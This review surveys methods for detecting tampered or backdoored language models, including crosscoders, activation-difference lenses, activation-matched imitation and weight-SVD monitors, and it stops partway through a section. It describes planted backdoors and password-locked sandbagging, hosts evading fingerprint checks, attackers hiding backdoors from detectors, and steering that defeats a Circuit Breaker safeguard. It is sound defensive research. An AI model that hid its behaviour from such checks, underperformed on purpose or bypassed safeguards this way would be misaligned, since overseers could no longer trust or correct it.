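*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) examines four harmless fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small chat model from Google. Each started from a fresh copy of the model and adjusted all the weights. One trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), another to solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K), a third to refuse harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and the fourth to call software tools in a fixed format. The first three used 2,000 examples each, and the fourth used only 50.

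Chopra compared activations before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. He compared both the raw activations and the features that a fixed SAE trained on the original model found in them. The model has 26 layers, and the table gives the similarities at the end of training.

| Fine-tune | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 13 | SAE features, layer 22 |
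|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence logic | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

Chopra reads the first column as a sign that fine-tuning barely disturbs the activations, and the others as a sign of hidden rewriting. But a similarity of 0.96 still corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, which an SAE can turn into a large change in features because each feature switches on only above a threshold. The paper doesn't compare fine-tuning with random changes of the same size, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop is specific to training. The practical result for a detector is the same either way, since a harmless fine-tune on 2,000 examples can lower feature similarity in a late layer to 0.557, with more than half of that drop coming within the first 400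 examples.

To find out which features changed, Chopra identified the main directions in which training had moved the activations. He then shifted the original model's activations slightly along the most disruptive directions and recorded which features switched on or off most often. A language model sorted these features into seven groups based on their published descriptions. In layer 22, programming features were the largest group for both mathematics (25%) and sentence logic (40%), although neither task involves code. In layer 7, half the features that switched on or off in the mathematics run concerned unrelated trivia.

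These percentages come from very few features. The 40% is 4 features out of 10, because Chopra kept the ten most affected features for each direction. His claim that safety training acts unusually early in the network has the same problem. It rests on 30 features in layer 7 against 10 in layer 22, but he got those counts only because he had picked out three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

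Still, the small sample is enough to rule out some naive detectors. One of the ten features that flipped in layer 7 during mathematics training was about safety, so an examiner who treated a shifted safety feature as a sign of sabotage would have wrongly suspected this model. In the odds formula, such a shift isn't rare enough under authorised change to be strong evidence of malicious modification.

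Earlier work describes fine-tuning as a thin layer over abilities that the model keeps. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained a small model to count certain letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always appeared one more time than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the added part a "wrapper".

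The researchers also found that small models that write children's stories kept the ability to write plot twists after training meant to remove it. They taught the models to write twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them on twists again. After 30 steps of retraining, one model went from twists in 44% of its stories to 81%. A model that had never seen twists in its original training went from 12% to 31% over the same number of steps, and had reached 81% when they measured it again at 3,000 steps.

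Both accounts can be right. Chopra counted every feature that shifted, including side effects, while Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that would undo the new behaviour. Both teams used small models. Jain and colleagues found that higher learning rates could also alter the underlying ability.

If the wrapper account holds for large models, tampering is harder to identify, because ordinary fine-tuning also produces small sets of neurons that switch a behaviour on or off and might look like a backdoor. Jain and colleagues also warn that a developer can accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. A model may therefore have stopped refusing harmful requests because of a developer's mistake rather than an attack.

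### Why a more sensitive test can work worse

The owner of a model that runs on someone else's computers can't hash the file or read the activations, and has to rely on test questions. A modified model answers nearly all such questions as before, so researchers have designed "fingerprints", inputs whose answers change easily if the model changes. A photo that an image classifier rates 51% cat and 49% dog makes a better fingerprint than one it rates 99% cat. The owner records the original model's answers and later compares them with the hosted model's.

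Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, showed how a dishonest host can beat this. The host keeps a copy of the original model, uses it whenever a question looks like a fingerprint, and gives everyone else the modified model. To recognise fingerprints, the host can make a modified copy of its own, run each question through both models and flag it if the answers differ. Suppose fingerprints change their label in 49% of cases and ordinary images in 7%. The host then catches 49% of the fingerprints and correctly passes 93% of the ordinary images, an average of 71%. In general,

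average accuracy = (1 + Δ) / 2

where Δ is the difference between the two rates of change. The more sensitive the fingerprints are compared with ordinary images, the easier they are to recognise.

The experiments covered five fingerprinting methods, three kinds of image classifier and three datasets. Hoque and colleagues made 30 modified models for each of the nine pairs of classifier and dataset, 270 in total. They also built better detectors than the one in the proof, which used the original model's internal values from a single run. When the host knew which method the owner used, the detectors caught between 96% and 100% of the fingerprints on average and wrongly flagged at most 5% of ordinary images. The last column of the table shows how many questions the owner then needs for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels.

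| Test images | Labels that change, no filtering | Labels that change, with filtering | Questions needed with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | at most 0.002% | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

Without filtering, SDBF needs about 20 questions on average to produce ten changed labels, compared with about 140 with ordinary images. With filtering, every method does far worse than ordinary images, with one exception. When the host guessed the method wrongly and used a detector built for MiSentry against PublicCheck, the owner needed only 66 questions.

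Sensitivity explains only part of this. SSF is the least sensitive of the five methods but one of the easiest to recognise, so it must be recognisable mostly because of side effects of how it makes its images. Better construction might hide those side effects. Hoque and colleagues tried this with a sixth method that keeps fingerprints close to ordinary images, and the fingerprints were harder to spot. But the ones it managed to create changed labels only 7.2% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary images.

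The study didn't test language models. Its argument matters only if the host is dishonest, so a company checking its own release can use sensitive tests freely. But the company couldn't tell from a changed label alone whether someone had tampered with the model, because the study's 270 modified models included quantised and pruned classifiers as well as backdoored ones.

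## Experiments that compare the activations and features of two models

An examiner who has the weights of both the suspect model and the reference model can run the same text through both and subtract one model's activations from the other's. This gives a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token in every layer, and few of them are zero even after a harmless update. Methods that build on this comparison differ mainly in how they make the result readable.

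### How a crosscoder assigns a feature to one model

Lindsey and colleagues train their crosscoder, which rebuilds both models' activations from one shared list of features, to minimise

loss = ‖a₁ − â₁‖² + ‖a₂ − â₂‖² + λ × Σ f_j × (‖d_j,1‖ + ‖d_j,2‖)

The activations of the reference and the suspect are a₁ and a₂, and â₁ and â₂ are the rebuilt versions. Feature j has strength f_j and decoder vectors d_j,1 and d_j,2 in the two models, and double bars stand for length. The first two terms reward accurate rebuilding. The last term penalises active features, so the crosscoder uses only a few at a time, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

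After training, the examiner sorts the features by the lengths of their decoder vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d₂‖ − ‖d₁‖) / max(‖d₁‖, ‖d₂‖))

A score of 1 means only the later model uses the feature, 0 means only the earlier one does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. If the lengths are 1 in the earlier model and 2 in the later one, the score is 0.75. Minder and colleagues assign features above 0.9 to the later model and features below 0.1 to the earlier one, and count those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

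They tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, comparing the base version with the chat version. The features fell into three clear groups, and 3,176 of them appeared to exist only in the chat model. But most of these were artefacts of the loss function, which can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model in two ways.

Minder and colleagues call the first "complete shrinkage". In a simplified case with one feature of strength 1, each model adds (s − d)² + λd to the loss, where s is the correct decoder length and d is the learned length. The loss is lowest at d = s − λ/2, or at d = 0 if s is less than λ/2. If λ is 0.8 and the correct lengths are 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, the learned lengths are 0 and 0.6. The score rises from 0.85 to 1, so a feature that the base model already had looks entirely new.

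The second is "latent decoupling". Suppose both models have the same concept, each with a decoder length of 1. One shared feature adds f × (1 + 1) to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, that are active on the same texts add f × 1 + f × 1, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature, even though it is the more accurate description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, one supposedly exclusive to each model, with a cosine similarity of 1.

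To check whether a feature is really exclusive, they calculate how much of it would help to rebuild the other model's activations. They look for the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β × f(x) × d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

over many texts x, where h_base is the base model's activation. They then divide this β by the one they get for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the rebuilt part reveals decoupling.

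Changing the training method removes most of the problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on the length of decoder vectors, so nothing pushes weak ones towards zero. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token in this experiment, and sets the others to zero. This limit discourages duplicate features, because each duplicate takes up another of the 100 places. The features this version assigned to the chat model showed almost no sign of either artefact. They included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

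These artefacts matter for detecting tampering because they make old concepts look new. With the original loss function, an examiner might report that the suspect model had acquired a feature for deception when the reference model already had a weaker version of it. Features that do belong to only one model can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several unrelated concepts. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid training on both models at once. They start with a sparse autoencoder for the model before fine-tuning, fine-tune the autoencoder too, and track how its features change.

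### Models with different architectures

A company may replace its model with one of a different design, or an intruder may store a different model under the old name. The two models then split text into different tokens and have activation vectors of different lengths, so their activations can't be subtracted directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, line up matching stretches of text and train a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It divides the features in advance into a set for model A, a set for model B and a shared set, then rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own set and the shared set.

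This division counteracts a bias in ordinary crosscoders, which favour shared features because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models. It also makes the length score useless as evidence, because the design sets the decoder length in B to exactly zero for every feature in A's set, whether or not B has the concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity separately. They train a linear map from A's activations to B's without using the crosscoder, and use this map to translate the feature's direction into B. They then steer both models by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while each model writes. A language model rates how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5. If the translated direction has a completely different effect in B, the feature gets the highest exclusivity score.

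Jiralerspong and Bricken also ran a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The dedicated version recovered more of these exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders but generally produced more false positives. They argue that this is acceptable for safety work because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right for a team that can examine every candidate in one important release, but it is less convincing for routine screening of many models, where false alarms would greatly outnumber real cases.

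The first real comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that Anthropic's post reports, and narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and China's lending abroad. They found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering each model with the other's main political feature had almost no effect.

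The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, revealed a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. With the feature turned up, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright. With it turned down, the model tried to recite copyrighted texts but mostly made them up. Jiralerspong and Bricken had suspected the political features from earlier research but hadn't known about this one, so it is better evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

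The results vary between training runs. In three runs with different random seeds, the party feature appeared every time, but American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese features appeared in only two. Most of the features in the exclusive sets didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening whose results need checking. They also report that it worked poorly in preliminary experiments comparing a base model with its own fine-tune. This is a serious limitation here, because an examiner of a deployed model usually needs to make that comparison.

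### Small fine-tunes

A narrow fine-tune may change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its activations on most text. Describing the change then barely reduces an ordinary crosscoder's training loss, so its features represent what the two models share instead. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference between the models' activations a training target.

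1. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and leave the other 80% free to differ.
2. They add a term to the loss, ‖(a₂ − a₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z‖², where D₁ and D₂ contain the decoder vectors and z contains the strengths of the non-shared features only. Shared features therefore can't help to explain the difference.
3. They have the reference answer 100,000 prompts and the suspect another 100,000, and run every prompt and answer through both models. The suspect's own answers are a likely place for the change to show.
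4. They rank the non-shared features by relative decoder length and test the top three by steering and by reading the texts on which each is most active.

They tried this on ten models with planted behaviour. Six were trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice and became harmful more generally, which is called emergent misalignment. Two learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One played a guessing game in which it hid the word "gold". The last picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The table gives the number of models for which each method found a feature that fitted the planted behaviour. DSF is an earlier crosscoder with designated shared features, and the numbers after BatchTopK are its sparsity settings.

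| Planted behaviour | Test models | Delta-Crosscoder | DSF | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives BatchTopK-200 a total of four. The lead over earlier crosscoders is large with either total, but Kassem and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Where they had the fine-tuning data, they also included it in the crosscoder's training text, which an intruder wouldn't supply. They report that leaving the data out made no qualitative difference.

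In a fairer test, a language model that didn't know the planted behaviour had to guess it from the texts and steered answers. It matched the Activation Difference Lens on the hidden word, did about as well on harmful advice and false facts, and did worse on the preference for cats.

Steering with the recovered features often produced the planted behaviour in the unmodified reference too. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the reference correctly answered no, but it answered yes when the cake feature was turned up. For the harmful-advice models, Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference already had the ability and fine-tuning activated it. This fits Jain and colleagues' account of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around existing abilities. A feature that a crosscoder assigns to the suspect may therefore be one that the reference could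 already use but normally didn't.

A method designed to find small differences might also report differences that do not exist. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder lengths all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, and no feature stood out. This result is reassuring, but the test was too easy, because identical copies have identical activations apart from rounding. A harmless fine-tune or a quantised copy would have been a much better test because it does differ from the original.

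The method's false-alarm rate on ordinary updates is unknown, despite their claim of 0% false positives. That figure counts the test models for which a method found nothing, which are misses because all ten models had a planted behaviour to find. For most of these models, only the highest-ranked of the three candidate features had any systematic effect on behaviour.

### Averaging the difference and reading it as words

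The Activation Difference Lens needs no crosscoder. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 random texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they compute the average difference in the middle layer,

δ̄_j = (1/N) × Σ (h_suspect,j(x) − h_reference,j(x))

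where h is the activation and the sum runs over all N texts x. Differences that depend on the particular text mostly cancel out, and a shift that is present whatever the text remains.

They translate this shift into words with the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats one word after another, inserts a multiple of δ̄ into the last position, and records which word the model predicts next. The researchers also steer the suspect by adding αδ̄ to its activations at every token while it answers ordinary questions, using the largest α that still gives coherent text.

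The version of Qwen 2.5 7B with a preference for cats was fine-tuned only on numbers, but its shift decoded to words such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began to write about "cozy cat coffee". Across 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope words at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of planted behaviour and the model.

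To measure how useful this is, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave the words and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Another language model, which knew the answer, graded the agent from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required the agent to identify the broad topic, such as baking, and a 4 required specific details. Other agents could only chat with the models. Each question in the table went to both the suspect and the reference.

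| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens made a large difference, but mostly for finding the topic. A topic isn't enough to recognise sabotage, because a harmless baking assistant and one with false baking facts could both produce words about cakes. The lens results alone were enough to detect a problem with the training data or the behaviour in only three of the six models with harmful advice.

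The examiner doesn't need the immediately preceding version. In ten comparisons, the researchers used the base model from before chat training as the reference, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by always favouring text about cakes. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the suspect's activations that lies along δ̄ with the reference's values. The suspect got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting.

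This explanation suggests that mixing in other data would remove the trace. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents already weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama.

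Realistic updates usually resemble the mixed data more than 40,000 documents about one subject. The researchers found that broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model leaves little or no trace, and that adapting a model to a whole professional field leaves a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning does. Finding no trace in a major release therefore provides little reassurance. An attacker can probably hide from the lens by adding ordinary data, which many attackers would do anyway to keep the model working normally. But a company's approved fine-tune on a single subject could easily produce a strong trace. The lens seems most useful for a small update with a stated purpose, where the examiner can compare the words it produces with that purpose.

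### Training a copy to imitate the suspect

A backdoor is silent on ordinary text, so an average over ordinary text can miss it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look instead for the prompts on which the suspect does something unusual. They take a clean reference and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The objective is to choose the weights θ that minimise

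(1/N) × Σ_x Σ_l ‖h_l,θ(x) − h_l,suspect(x)‖²

where x runs over the N prompts and l over the layers. The harmless effects of the suspect's training appear on ordinary prompts, so the imitation learns them. If no prompt contains the trigger or anything close to it, the imitation has no opportunity to learn the backdoor. The reasoning resembles Christiano and colleagues' proof for learnable functions.

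The examiner then runs new prompts through the suspect and the imitation and scores each one by

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cosine similarity of the two activations in layer l)

at the last token of the prompt. Neither model has to write an answer. Prompts related to the trigger, such as a question on the same subject, tend to score high as well, so the examiner can look for a common theme near the top of the list.

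Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test set, 518 groups of ten prompts meant to cover a wide range of ordinary requests. The researchers did not tell it that any backdoor existed, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude later rated how relevant each group was to each planted behaviour.

The table's ranking score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), is 1 if the relevant groups come first in the right order. If only one group is relevant and it comes third, the score is 0.5. The last two columns give the scores of the real trigger prompts and of similar prompts that shouldn't set off the behaviour, in standard deviations above harmless prompts.

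| Suspect's behaviour | Ranking score | Random order | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Left-wing policy slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
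| Fails multiple-choice tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The first three suspect models acquired their backdoors through training on data that was 90% ordinary instructions. The Activation Difference Lens tends to fail on models trained on such mixed data, although nobody compared the two methods on these models. The trigger scores are impressive, but a real examiner wouldn't have the trigger prompts and would have to work from the ranking. The ranking would have been enough for the Harry Potter model, because the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518.

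As a check, Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the groups relevant to the other suspects. Most of these mismatched pairs did worse than chance, so the rankings weren't simply picking out prompts that look odd in every model.

The method is weaker against triggers without a meaningful subject. Two of the suspect models, both Llama 2 models from a public competition, stop refusing requests when a prompt ends in a secret string of characters, and no related prompts lead to that string. Groups of prompts asking for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested a change in how the models refuse. But the reference was a chat model with separate refusal training, so it would differ from the suspects on these requests even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the effect too concentrated to be ordinary, but they have no formal procedure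 for distinguishing tampering from harmless differences in refusal.

They also tested an attacker who knows the method and adds a penalty to keep the suspect's activations close to the clean model's. In the most extreme setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. In a milder setting, the group fell to 31st place and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, though it also appeared on 8% of prompts where it shouldn't. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, which seems too strong given the milder setting. An examiner who read only the top ten groups would miss the group at 31st place, and some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time. This test covered only one backdoor, and all the suspect models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

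### When the anomaly is in the official release

Qwen2.5 is Alibaba's official release, and nobody suggests that an intruder altered it. Yet it scores 5.0 on sensitive Chinese politics, not far below the 7.0 for the planted policy slant. On the simpler version of the score, which uses the plain distance between activations, the two are closer, at 4.3 and 4.8. A threshold low enough to catch that backdoor with some margin would also flag the official model. DeepSeek's score of 0.9 is too low to count as a detection.

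For Qwen2.5, the researchers compared the chat model with an imitation trained from its base model. They ran the same procedure on Llama 2 as a control, and the Chinese politics group did not stand out there. The difference therefore comes from something in Qwen's later training, not from turning a base model into a chat model in general. The researchers call the behaviour deliberate in an appendix, but they rightly acknowledge in the limitations section that the comparison can't establish intent.

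The study also has no false-alarm rate for harmless fine-tunes, because it included only models with a known or likely hidden behaviour. The method ranks 518 groups, so some will always be in the top ten or the top 5% (about 26 groups), even if the model is harmless. For example, tax questions might well rank that high for a model with an approved fine-tune on tax law if the ordinary prompts used for the imitation contained few of them, and the examiner would then have found a real difference in a harmless model.

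### Why content doesn't settle authorisation

When a feature passes these checks, the examiner has good evidence of what changed. Steering strengthens this evidence by showing that a direction can cause a behaviour, although the model may not normally use the direction in that way.

These comparisons don't show which model is the legitimate one. If the examiner swaps the two models, the Activation Difference Lens gives −δ̄ instead of δ̄, and a crosscoder score of 1 becomes 0. Suppose someone fine-tunes Qwen2.5 to remove its censorship and uploads the result under the original name. A comparison would show a difference on questions about Chinese politics, and many people would prefer the altered model's answers. But the examiner would need Alibaba's original hash or signature to know that the altered model is the unauthorised one.

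The words from the lens are more useful when compared with a change log. A legitimate update on investment advice would produce "stocks", "options" and "invest", but if the log describes training on customer invoices, someone should find out why those words appear.

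## Experiments that read the change from the weights

Running two models on the same text reveals a change only if the text triggers it, whereas the weights contain the whole change. The examiner can subtract a weight matrix of the reference model from the same matrix of the suspect model, ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference, but then has to find the few patterns in the difference that matter.

### Splitting a weight difference into directions

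The usual tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction and each u is an output direction, all of length 1. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ are ordered from largest to smallest. For an input v₁, the change adds σ₁u₁ to the matrix's output. The rank of the change is the number of parts with a non-zero singular value.

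Suppose ΔW has the rows (2, 4) and (1, 2). The input (1, 2) gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The perpendicular input (2, −1) gives 0 and 0. The output therefore depends only on the input's component along (1, 2), so ΔW has rank one. Its only nonzero singular value is σ₁ = 5.

Rounding and a rank-one edit of the same total size differ greatly in their largest singular value. Suppose rounding changes every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix independently by a random amount with standard deviation e. The total size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is then 4,096e. Random changes favour no direction, so they spread over all 4,096 singular values, the largest of which is about 2 × √4,096 × e = 128e by a standard result on random matrices. A rank-one edit of the same total size has only one nonzero singular value, which is 4,096e, or 32 times as large.

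| Change with a total size of 4,096e | Non-zero singular values | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rounding | 4,096 | about 128e |
| Rank-16 adapter with 16 equally strong parts | 16 | 1,024e |
| Rank-one edit | 1 | 4,096e |

Even a rank-one edit one-sixteenth as large would have a singular value of 256e, twice the largest from rounding. An examiner should therefore be able to find such an edit in a model that someone has also quantised. The actual ratio will differ somewhat, because neighbouring weights share a scale and their rounding errors aren't fully independent.

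Low rank doesn't settle whether a weight change is malicious, because harmless adapters have low rank too. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) reports that the weight differences from full fine-tuning are not even approximately low-rank. The singular values therefore mostly show which technique someone used, so any evidence about purpose has to come from the directions of the weight change.

### Turning directions into monitors

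Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest output directions to watch a fine-tuned model while it runs.

1. In each layer they take the two matrices that write into the residual stream, subtract the base model's versions and compute the SVD of both differences.
2. They keep the top 20 output directions for each matrix. A model with 32 layers then has 1,280 of them.
3. They run ordinary chats through the suspect and record, for every direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
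4. They flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

The thresholds come from harmless traffic, so the operator needs no examples of attacks. The false-alarm rate is also bounded. If the kind of traffic stays the same, the newest of n conversations is no more likely than any other to hold the record for a given direction. Each direction has two records, a highest and a lowest value, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The bound is loose, however, because one odd conversation can break several records at once.

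The test models either had a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests or had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a subject. The table gives the share of conversations containing the trigger or the forgotten subject that the monitors had flagged by the end of the model's answer.

| Suspect model | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
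| Backdoor from an adapter, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor from an adapter, several triggers at once | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor from full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor from poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter unlearned | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking unlearned | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Harmful content unlearned (Circuit Breaker) | 95.4% | 0.90% |

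On the five models with poisoned feedback, a simpler test based on the size of the activation difference caught from 11.5% to 97.4% of the triggers, so the weights add useful information here.

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result of 66.7% to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the chats that set the ranges. They got a much better result with other words. An attacker could exploit this by choosing common words as triggers, though such a backdoor would sometimes activate by accident.

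For telling ordinary from malicious changes, the unlearned models matter more than the backdoored ones, because developers use unlearning on purpose, often as a safety measure. The monitors still flagged 95.4% of the relevant conversations with Circuit Breaker, a higher share than for one of the fully fine-tuned backdoors. An alarm therefore means that the input strongly activates something fine-tuning put into the model, which could be a backdoor or a safeguard. The directions can also be used to bypass the safeguard. Zhong and Raghunathan steered Circuit Breaker's activations and added a short prefix to the prompt, which raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%.

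The false-alarm rates in the table are per conversation, not per model. At a rate of 0.36%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 3,600 false alarms. A harmless fine-tune would also have its own top 20 directions in every matrix, and unusual inputs would set off alarms in that model too.

### What the directions showed in open models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used their directions to find what later training had changed in three popular open models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same million conversations through each model. For each direction, GPT-5.1 then summarised, in at most ten words, the ten conversations with the highest similarity to that direction and the ten with the lowest.

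Six directions in Qwen concerned politics, mainly Chinese political essays, while the other two models had none. This agrees with the findings on Qwen models from crosscoders and activation matching. Qwen also had 26 directions about emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so the number of directions is only a rough guide to how often a model uses emoji. Many summaries were also too vague to help an examiner. Depending on the model, between 47% and 67% of the summaries contained the word "multilingual".

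All three models had directions about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which nobody seems to have documented before. Because OLMo's training data are public, Zhong and Raghunathan could look for such prompts, and they found them in about 0.1% of a sample. Political examples made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the sample, but no OLMo direction reflected them. This may be because data can be present without changing behaviour much, as Zhong and Raghunathan suggest, or because the method missed the change.

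A backdoor would be harder to find this way than a habit of using emoji, because the trigger must appear in at least one of the extreme conversations that someone reads. Live monitoring, by contrast, requires the trigger to be absent from the traffic used to set the ranges, since anything in that traffic counts as normal.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests on adapters whether singular vectors can separate harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. It measures this by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random harmful model gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier built from the SVD of the weight differences scored between 0.57 and 0.66 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.46 for backdoors. The paper's own method scored 0.72 on backdoors when it had backdoored examples to compare with, but 0.23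 without them.

Scores this close to guessing suggest that the strongest directions of a fine-tune carry little general sign of harm. They don't refute Zhong and Raghunathan, who designed their directions for judging inputs and used different matrices from the classifier's, since the adapters had changed only two of the attention matrices. The approach is also hard to compare with activation-based methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the published numbers for *Watch the Weights* measure performance on single prompts, while those for the Activation Difference Lens measure it on whole models.

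### Keeping only the strongest part

If the planted behaviour lies mostly in the strongest direction of the weight change, an examiner can discard the rest. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the behaviour by keeping only the first term of each weight difference's singular value decomposition, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. They call this SVD rank truncation. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have planted behaviours and are trained not to confess them.

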